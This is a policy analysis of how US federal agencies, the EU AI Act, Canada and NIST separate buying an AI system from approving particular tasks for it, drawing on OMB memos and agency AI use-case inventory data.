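# Separating the decision to acquire an AI system from the decision to deploy it

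## Having an AI system and being allowed to use it for a task

Organisations can buy or license AI systems, sign up for free trials, accept systems as gifts, or join a contract that another body has already negotiated. A company that develops AI trains its own. These are all forms of *acquisition*, which does not settle what work people may do with the system.

Buying most older software largely settled what it would be used for. An employer that bought a payroll package had more or less decided to run its payroll on it. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT are not tied to a particular task. The same product can edit an email, summarise a medical file or rank job applicants, and the people who signed the contract may have considered only the email.

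*Access* is the technical ability of particular people to use a system, for example through an account or an enabled feature. A *use case* is one system applied to one task, by named users, on named data, with a stated effect on people. A *task approval* is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to allow a particular use case. *Deployment* is the use of a system on real tasks whose outputs have consequences. An employee with an account has access, but permission to use the system for a task comes from a task approval, and being able to log in doesn't show that anyone has given one.

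### One licence, two tasks

A benefits agency might license a general-purpose assistant for its whole staff. Some employees might want it to draft their meeting minutes, while others, in the claims department, might want it to read incoming claims and flag any that look fraudulent so that investigators can take those first. Both groups would work under the same contract and security approval, and use the same kind of account.

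The two uses carry very different risks. If the assistant garbles the minutes, someone who attended the meeting will probably notice and correct them. A claimant whose claim it wrongly flags may wait weeks for money without learning why, and cannot see or correct the output. Flagging claims also means giving the assistant claimants' personal records, which it may never need for a staff meeting.

US federal rules reflect the difference. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, lets agencies report in bulk their use of AI for meeting transcripts and first drafts. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is *high-impact AI*, the government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

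But tasks with the same name can carry different risks. Drafting minutes of a hearing on whether a claimant qualifies for support is riskier than drafting minutes of a staff meeting. Similarly, under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI-made material counts as a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in making decisions. The definition of a use case therefore has to include the effect on people, and "drafting" on its own is too vague to approve.

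The fraud half of the example closely resembles a real case. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration was piloting a system to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans and had left the pilot out of its public list of AI uses. In January 2026 the agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. Its managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, but the inspector general thought it was, since the model could flag loans as fraudulent. This is arguable, because a flag that only puts a file in front of an investigator might not be a "principal basis" for anything. The answer depends on how the agency uses the flags, so rereading the contract could not settle it.

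### From contract to routine use

An organisation makes several decisions between wanting an AI system and relying on it. Organisations merge some of these decisions and make others out of order (a free trial, for instance, gives staff access before the other decisions are made), but each involves a different question.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Is the system worth obtaining at this price and on these terms? | The department that wants it, with procurement and legal staff |
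| Security approval | Will the information that goes into it be safe enough? | A senior official who answers for security risk |
| Access | Who gets an account, and with which features? | IT administrators and line managers |
| Task approval | May these people use it for this task, on this data? | Ideally whoever answers for the results of the task |
| Pilot | Does it work here, on a small scale and for a limited time? | The manager of the programme concerned |
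| Routine use | Is it reliable enough to depend on, and who will watch it? | The head of the programme |
| Wider use | Does the earlier approval still hold for new users, data or purposes? | Often nobody in particular |

A contract is weaker evidence of a system's fitness than it looks, because buyers often sign before they can try the product. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. The cities had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could access systems behind vendors' paywalls, and three employees regretted the terms only after harms had surfaced in use. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that OMB's acquisition rules have federal agencies make an initial determination of whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. That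 determination can only be a forecast, and our benefits agency might honestly forecast that its staff would use the system to write minutes.

Agencies can acquire some AI models without a purchase by downloading them under free, open-source licences. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts these models from its requirements but advises agencies to carry out due diligence "prior to use". With no purchase to review, the start of use is the natural point for a check.

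Security approval is the step that people most easily mistake for permission, partly because the US government calls it an *authorization to operate*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running an information system, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. Those controls don't cover how often the system is wrong about fraud. OMB therefore treats accepting the risk of an AI use case as a separate process from authorizing the information system.

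Cloud services can also be certified under FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. FedRAMP warns agencies that each must still decide whether "this cloud service, used this way" is acceptable for its mission. One certificate can cover many different uses. In announcing its FedRAMP clearance, OpenAI offers agencies its products for drafting and translation, and also for building case management tools and services for citizens.

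Security approval and task approval are less separate in practice than their definitions suggest. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, an agency should begin by describing the work, the users, the data and the prohibited uses, and the finished authorization should identify the approved use. An agency that followed this advice exactly would notice that its paperwork didn't cover fraud flagging. But it would still be asking security officials to approve the task, and they don't know how a wrongly flagged claim affects the claimant.

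Once an AI system is secure and paid for, staff get access almost automatically, and organisations tend to skip the decision about which tasks it may be used for. A manager who switches on accounts for 3,000 people has decided only who gets access. If nobody decides which tasks are allowed, staff will decide for themselves each time they enter a prompt. To prevent this, an organisation can set up a *go/no-go gate*, a point at which use may not start or widen until a named person decides on stated evidence.

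For the fraud task, the agency could gather evidence by running the assistant on its own past claims, where investigators already know the outcome, and counting the errors. This is *local validation*, which means testing a system on the user's own data and population instead of relying on the supplier's results. The agency could also run a *silent trial*, in which the assistant processes live claims but its flags are hidden from the people who decide them. Where a mistake would be grave, whoever approves the use might want a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the minutes, a few weeks of colleagues checking drafts would probably be enough.

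Unlike a silent trial, a *pilot* puts the system into real use, on a limited scale and for a limited time, to learn whether wider use is justified. It affects real claimants, so it needs its own approval. FedRAMP advises agencies to set the users, data, duration, prohibited uses and exit criteria before a pilot starts. Without exit criteria, a pilot can become routine use because nobody stops it. Jesse Lambert, a consultant to federal agencies, argues in Nextgov's *Why access to AI does not equal federal mission capability* that questions about data and about who reviews the outputs tend to come up only after a pilot has shown technical promise. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the incentives, because by then the tool has supporters.

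A *waiver* records an official's decision to run a system even though a required safeguard is missing. The decision may be poor, but it is explicit, and an auditor can find it later and ask about it.

An AI system that succeeds in a pilot will not necessarily succeed in every later use. A flagging tool that worked on housing claims may do badly on disability claims, where the files look different. OMB counts a significant change of context, scope or intended purpose as a "significant modification" when it would make earlier evaluations misleading, even if the software stays the same.

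Companies that train their own models have no vendor or contract, and their engineers may be able to use a new model as soon as it runs. For these companies, the corresponding decision is about *internal deployment*, which often happens before any public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available for access and use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The definition joins access and use, which is understandable because in a lab the two can come within minutes of each other. The paper also points out that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, and may give them powers that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Asking a model to explain a piece of code and letting it start a training run are very different uses. And because a company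 can keep adjusting an internal model without releasing it, there may be no obvious day on which to decide whether it can be used for a task.

### Three failures that look alike

People often use "unauthorised AI" for anything that bypasses the proper process. The term covers at least three different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

When an employee uses an AI tool that nobody approved, acquisition, access and deployment happen in one act by one person. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency pastes notes into a free website before the agency has a licence for any tool. Johnson and colleagues heard of a similar case from a city IT director, who recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have divulged residents' information to its vendor. Procurement rules can make such use easy. In some of the cities they studied, the rules sorted risk by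 price, so staff could obtain free or cheap tools at their own discretion without telling anyone.

Another failure is using an approved tool for an unapproved task. The agency licenses the assistant for taking minutes, and a caseworker in claims later starts asking it which files look suspicious. Blocking websites would not help here, because the caseworker is using the official system with an official account. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which public employees used general-purpose tools in casework as sensitive as child welfare.

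The last is approval without evidence, where a manager approves fraud flagging because the system passed its security review or the vendor's demonstration went well. The cities' ordinary IT reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software, but typically not whether the system did its job accurately. One interviewee's team had bought a chatbot without considering that it might give out false information. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the US tax authority has hundreds of uses for AI and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks. The lack of a risk assessment does not show whether anyone approved those uses, so they could belong either here or under unapproved tasks.

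Only the unapproved task and the approval without evidence involve treating access as permission. In both, the organization has approved a contract or a security plan, and somebody treats that approval as permission to use the system for a particular task. Nobody has approved the task in the first case, and nobody has grounds to approve it in the second. With an unapproved tool, there was no earlier approval to misapply. A survey that finds many workers using tools their employer never provided has therefore measured a different problem.

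### What a true frequency would require

A researcher could measure how often organisations skip the task decision by calculating the share of use cases in operation that began without prior task approval. This would require a start date and an approval date for every use case. To catch approvals made without evidence, the researcher would also need to know what the approver had seen.

No public data set holds all of this. The closest is probably the inventory of AI uses that US civilian agencies compile each year, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists every field in it. Agencies report when a use became operational and whether it has an authorization to operate, but the inventory has no field for who approved the task or when. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies also report whether they have completed an impact assessment, but not the date,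 so the inventory doesn't show whether the assessment was done on time. OMB counts a use as operational if an agency has it "actively authorized or utilized", so that label alone doesn't show whether the use was authorized, under way, or both.

The denominator, the number of uses, is no more reliable. OMB lists 20 common uses, including meeting summaries and first drafts, that an agency may report once no matter how many offices rely on them. Suppose that in March the benefits agency approved its AI assistant for writing minutes, and in May it began using the assistant, without approval, to flag fraud. If each use is counted separately, half lack approval. But if the agency lists only "AI assistant, general office use", with a security authorization beside it, a reader will see nothing wrong.

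Inventories are also incomplete. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. The inventory that appeared in March 2026 listed seven use cases. Compilers work from the paperwork that formal approval creates, so uses that began informally are probably the most likely to be missing, in which case official records understate how common such uses are.

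Surveys can capture informal use, but the workers who answer them may not know whether a manager once approved the task. Interviews are better for learning how a step gets missed than how often it happens. Johnson and colleagues, for example, found their interviewees through professional contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Audits and news reports describe single cases in detail, usually after something has gone wrong, and rarely count uses that nobody had reason to investigate.

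## What written rules require between purchase and use

Written rules show whether organisations must get task approval before using an AI system, but not whether they actually get it. Nobody has counted how often organisations skip it.

Two memoranda that OMB issued on 3 April 2025 govern how US federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). Neither covers AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the requirements described here.

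### Buying under M-25-22

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies to consider how they will use an AI system before they acquire it. While defining their needs, agencies must identify "reasonably foreseeable" use cases and forecast whether any will be high-impact. When practicable, they must tell bidders about any high-impact use they plan or think likely, so that the winner can supply documentation for a later impact assessment. Before choosing a winner, they must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often had no chance to run such tests.

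The contract must let the agency keep testing the system. For this local validation, agencies must run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves. The vendor should have no access to those data, which should be as close as possible to those in real use. OMB only suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features to a product already in service, although a new feature can create a new use case without any purchase.

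Some AI never goes through these checks. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, and OMB's example is a word processor that suggests text. An assistant added in an update to office software may therefore not count as an acquisition. M-25-21 applies to AI functions rather than purchases, so it would still seem to cover a caseworker's use of that assistant to decide claims.

The two memos also word a shared definition differently. In M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. A footnote in M-25-22 cites that definition but gives it as "the primary basis". A contracting officer who relied on the footnote could conclude that fraud flags don't qualify if investigators also make their own checks, and leave the high-impact terms out of the contract. M-25-21 is the source of the definition, so its wording presumably governs,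 but the contract may be signed before anyone notices the discrepancy.

### Who signs for a high-impact use

M-25-22 leaves the decision about use to M-25-21. There, OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks
- complete an AI impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically
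- monitor the system in use for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that rents a model usually can't inspect its code or training data, but OMB still requires the agency to test it. The agency must either query the service and observe the outputs, or send the vendor evaluation data and get the results back.

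The impact assessment is the closest thing in the memo to a formal decision on whether to deploy. The agency must state the purpose of the use and compare its expected benefit with the existing process. It must also examine whether the data and the model suit that purpose, how the use could affect people's privacy and civil rights, and what it will cost. Someone then signs to accept the risk.

OMB doesn't say which post that person should hold. Agencies must let "trained and accountable" officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and OMB encourages agencies to pick whoever is responsible for the mission outcome of the use. At the benefits agency this would probably be the head of claims. A good argument for that choice is that the head of claims knows what happens to a claimant whose payment stops for six weeks. But they may also be under pressure to catch more fraud, which gives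 them a reason to accept the risk.

An independent reviewer is supposed to correct for this. The reviewer must work within the agency and must not have been involved in "the development". Their comments go into the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must receive them. However, the reviewer can't block the use, and the test of independence is weak for anything an agency buys. Read literally, it excludes only the system's developers, who work for the vendor, so the manager who chose the product could apparently review it.

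Even so, the signed assessment amounts to a task approval. M-25-21 has no equivalent for uses that are not high-impact. For those, OMB tells agencies to write a general policy on acceptable use of generative AI, which seems proportionate for a task like writing meeting minutes.

Someone has to notice when a use becomes high-impact. A caseworker who starts asking the minutes assistant which claims look suspicious has probably begun a high-impact use, but the agency will not apply any of the seven practices until an official learns of it. M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who must set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, but that process can only consider the uses that people report.

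For uses that do get reported, OMB puts the burden of proof on the agency. It presumes that certain listed uses, including benefits decisions and the detection of benefit fraud, are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition has to document this in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. This would apply to officials who believed, as managers at the Small Business Administration did, that a fraud-detection pilot was not high-impact. Having a human check every flag wouldn't by itself exempt the pilot, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

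### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies can run a pilot without the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People who interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

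OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot, so the chief AI officer decides what counts as "limited." The opt-out is weakest in fraud detection, where claimants need it most, because an agency is unlikely to let them decline the search and can say that an opt-out isn't possible. The certification does at least give the pilot a named official and a record.

The chief AI officer may waive one of the practices only by finding in writing, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver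 and the reasons for it.

Oddly, a small pilot or a waiver needs the chief AI officer's approval, while a programme manager can approve full use of the same system on every claim in the country. OMB presumably requires the higher approval because pilots and waivers, unlike ordinary deployments, don't come with an assessment. The quality of decisions about the largest uses therefore depends heavily on the quality of the assessment.

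Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", and if it can't properly reduce the risks, it must stop the use. OMB doesn't require the agency to cancel the contract as well. The benefits agency would have to stop using the assistant to flag claims, but its staff could still use it to draft minutes under the same licence.

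### What changed from the 2024 memos, and when to assess

The 2025 memos replaced a pair from the Biden administration. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered use and had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, gave agencies until 1 November 2024 to find their existing contracts for such AI and another month to bring them into compliance. M-25-22 applies only to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, and to later renewals and extensions. An agency with a long contract might not have to revisit its terms for years, although M-25-21 covers how it uses the system in the meantime.

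Most of the minimum practices remain. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares the two versions and finds that the pilot exemption is new. The chief AI officer or an advisory board used to conduct the independent review, but now an internal reviewer can do it. Agencies also no longer have to give the public plain-language notice of these systems or offer people an opt-out from high-impact decisions.

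Commentators disagree about whether the 2025 waiver test is more permissive than the earlier one. Langevin thinks it is, because it allows a waiver when compliance would be an unacceptable impediment. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the earlier waiver process as retained. Brookings seems to be right about the test, since M-24-10 already contained the "unacceptable impediment" ground. Langevin also has a broader worry that doesn't depend on the test's wording, which is that chief AI officers with different resources will use their discretion very differently.

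Langevin also reports that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in an acquisition to assess risks and impacts. This finding comes from earlier work on AI guidance added to the general procurement rules, so it isn't a test of the 2025 memos. The memos make the sequence somewhat clearer. An agency forecasts its uses when it defines what it needs, looks for new risks before it selects a vendor, and completes the impact assessment before it deploys the system.

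The memos set a deadline for the assessment but no start date. An agency can sign the contract, pay for a year of licences and train its staff before it begins the assessment, and still comply. Refusing to deploy the system at that point means writing off money and admitting a mistake. An agency that did the assessment before the award would have cheaper options, but it would be assessing a product it hadn't yet configured, for uses it had only guessed at. There may be no single right moment, in which case two smaller assessments would make more sense than one.

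### Why a security authorization is not a task approval

M-25-22 also requires an agency to obtain an authorization to operate before deploying any AI that it runs as an information system. OMB keeps this authorization separate from accepting the risk of a use, and a high-impact use needs both. An agency could easily mistake the authorization for the final permission because it comes after the award.

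The benefits agency's assistant needs one security authorization, however many tasks it performs. It needs no impact assessment for minutes, but it needs one for fraud flags and perhaps another if staff want it to recommend who is eligible. OMB lets agencies streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, but minutes and fraud flags are not closely related.

An agency can change the purpose of an AI system without affecting the system's security. The agency may then have no security reason to reopen the authorization, even though its earlier accuracy tests are no longer relevant.

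A FedRAMP certification is further still from the task, because its assessors can't know what each agency will later ask the service to do.

### The EU: duties follow the purpose

The European Union's AI Act applies to both companies and public bodies, and it splits responsibility between providers and deployers, terms defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 26*. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer*, such as a benefits agency that licenses an assistant, uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

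The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. For most software, high-risk status depends on the *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive areas, which include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. Employers must inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even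 when used as instructed, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

Most of these duties concern how to run a system and assume that somebody has already decided to run it. There are two exceptions. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU's database. And police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images must, in most cases, request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. This authorisation requirement is the closest of these duties to a task approval, and it is stricter than anything in OMB's memos because it applies to one investigation at a time and a court can review the decision.

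According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of Annex III system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, and how the system might harm those people. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs.

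The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. It does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 has no counterpart to OMB's signature. A deployer could describe serious risks, explain how it would handle complaints, submit the form and start using the system. In similar cases it can also rely on an existing assessment by the provider, which weakens the reason for having deployers assess their own settings.

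A general-purpose assistant complicates the split between acquisition and deployment, because its provider may never have intended it for detecting benefits fraud. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of that system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A benefits agency that ignored such a clause would take on a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help. This is a much stronger reason to approve tasks one by one than anything in Articles 26 and 27.

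How often this will happen depends partly on the Commission's draft guidelines. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads them as placing the burden on whoever directs a multi-purpose system to a high-risk use, but also as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes from the start. A provider that wants to exclude such uses has to do so clearly across all its materials, and its examples and marketing can undo the exclusion. The draft guidelines are consistent with OMB's position on human review. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that human involvement doesn't change a system's high-risk status. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be harder to discern, which makes it harder for a deployer to know when it has changed that purpose.

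None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III areas. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that other EU safety laws already cover. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies. A high-risk system already on the market or in service by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, so a private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep using it without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

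### Canada and NIST: an explicit yes or no

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or assist the officials who make them. Before such a system goes into production, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. The directive requires no special approval to operate a system at the two lower levels. A level three system needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a level four system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

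Canada therefore moves the decision to more senior officials as the stakes rise, whereas OMB tries to keep it at the lowest appropriate level. The Canadian approach makes it harder for an enthusiastic programme manager to approve a dangerous use alone, but it also sends the decision to people who know less about the work. It works only if departments answer the questionnaire honestly, because a department that understates the effects will be assigned a level that requires no approval.

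NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) states the decision most plainly. Organisations should first study a system's context and likely effects, then use the findings to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy it. After measuring the risks, they should determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The wording allows them to answer no, which a form with a space for accepting the risk does not obviously encourage. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation chooses who decides and how much evidence is enough.

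The texts agree fairly well on what someone should examine before use, but differ more on who has to decide and what happens if nobody does.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | If the step is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (US) | A new AI contract, renewal or extension | Agency buyers, advised by a team from several departments | Forecast of likely uses; tests of proposals where practicable | The memo sets no penalty |
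| M-25-21 (US) | A high-impact use | The official who accepts the risk; the chief AI officer for pilots and waivers | Testing and an impact assessment with internal review | The agency must stop using the AI function |
| Authorization to operate (US) | Running an information system | A senior official who answers for security risk | Security and privacy controls | The agency may not deploy the system |
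| AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 (EU, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Use of a high-risk system | The deployer, with no named signatory | Provider's instructions; for public bodies and some firms, a rights assessment | Penalties set by member states |
| AI Act, Article 25 (EU, same dates) | Turning a system to a high-risk purpose | Whoever changes the purpose | Everything the Act requires of a provider | Penalties set by member states |
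| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | A system for administrative decisions going into production | Deputy head at level three, Treasury Board at level four | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | An organisation's choice to follow it | Left to the organisation | Study of context and effects; measurement of risks | Nothing |

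## What public records show about US agencies

US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year and, for the riskiest uses, report whether they carried out the checks that M-25-21 requires. These lists are the closest thing to a public count of how often agencies use AI without first deciding on the task, but they are self-reported, and agencies left many of the most important fields blank.

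### How agencies compile the inventory

An executive order created the inventory in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. Each year, OMB issues instructions and agencies ask their offices what AI they use. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, sends out an annual request and relies on the people in charge of each use to answer it. For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to report to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish their lists by 28 January 2026.

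For each use, the agency gives a stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and states whether the use is high-impact. OMB requires nine further answers about safeguards only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed. These include whether the agency tested the system before deployment and completed an impact assessment. If an agency relabels a deployed, high-impact use as a pilot or as not high-impact, it no longer has to give these answers.

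The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't take part in the inventory. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. They may also keep entries off the public list when the law allows it, though OMB does not let them do so just to avoid embarrassment. These omissions can be large. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that in December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one.

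### The 2025 figures

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the exact total as 3,611 but reports a rise of 105%, because it uses a 2024 figure of 1,757, probably an early count, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Martorana's *AI in Action* (2025), written when she was the government's chief information officer, put the 2024 total at "more than 1,700".

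Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase by Brookings' count. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started listing research and development projects and had not greatly changed what it did.

Most of the listed uses are not in routine operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The other 338 have no recorded stage.

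The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many tasks people give to AI. According to FedScoop, an OMB official said that more than three-quarters of a group of large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Agencies can report common uses collectively, so those of 10,000 employees may appear as only one or two entries, and their other uses may not appear at all.

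Three departments account for 384 of the 445 high-impact uses: Veterans Affairs (VA), Justice, and Homeland Security. VA gave that label to 215 of its 367 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of 447, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the department had downgraded several systems it once thought could significantly affect the public. Both departments run large health programmes, so the gap probably comes more from how they read the definition than from what their AI does. VA reads it broadly, and *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026) notes that even the chatbot that helps veterans find things on VA's website counts as high-impact.

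### What agencies reported about safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. A tool with one of nine answers blank counts the same as a tool with all nine blank, so the figure doesn't show which checks were missing.

AI Analytics breaks the answers down by safeguard, sorting the agencies' varied wording into common categories. Its figures cover all 445 high-impact uses, including pilots and projects that have not started. Agencies don't have to answer the safeguard questions for those.

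| Safeguard, all 445 high-impact uses | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
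| Consultation with users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

We can learn very little from the blanks, because many of those uses were not deployed and OMB requires answers only for deployed uses. Most of the 128 uses with an answer about impact assessments were therefore presumably in operation. Agencies reported that the assessment was still "in progress" for 91 of the 128, although M-25-21 requires that assessment before deployment. Some of the 91 may be older tools that had passed an earlier assessment, but their agencies had not finished the one that now applied.

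The MeriTalk reporter Hansen found, for example, that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact AI uses, which help with tasks such as biometric matching and vehicle tracking. Other parts of the Justice Department gave similar answers. The April 2026 deadline had not yet passed, so the department was not breaking the new rule.

The 2024 inventory gives a reason to doubt that every blank in the 2025 list means a missing check. Martorana reported that by mid-December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses they then classed as affecting rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Brookings matched about a thousand entries across the two years, and 175 of those flagged in 2024 were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies had presumably already assessed most of the 175, even if the 2025 list shows a blank.

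Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA in particular had published much more about its safeguards in 2024. She thought VA might still be taking the same care, but she was less confident of that without the published details.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI uses comply with M-25-21 or stop them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

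VA had completed the most documentation. It published an updated inventory that filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also moved four other uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", so the requirement no longer applied to them. OMB's combined file does not seem to include VA's answers, even though Government Executive reports an update on 14 April. The file shows finished testing for only 45 uses across the government, half the number VA alone had deployed. The table above therefore mostly describes the position before the deadline, and Brookings' 85% probably does too.

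The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. A Labor spokesperson didn't say how many uses the department had stopped, and outsiders can't work it out because the earlier inventory had no risk labels.

Other agencies expressed more confidence in public statements than their inventories supported. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but the inventory entry for that use showed that NASA had not completed the independent review and was still developing its monitoring. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses, a pilot, and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two.

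The Department of Energy decided that two products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, were no longer high-impact. A single label can't be right for every use of a general-purpose tool. An engineer could use Copilot to edit a memo or to decide who gets access to a hazardous site, and the second task would need an assessment whatever the product's label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also relabelled a records management system, which sounds like a fair correction, but EPA had still not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows a first release on 10 February, after the January deadline, and revised files from April and May.

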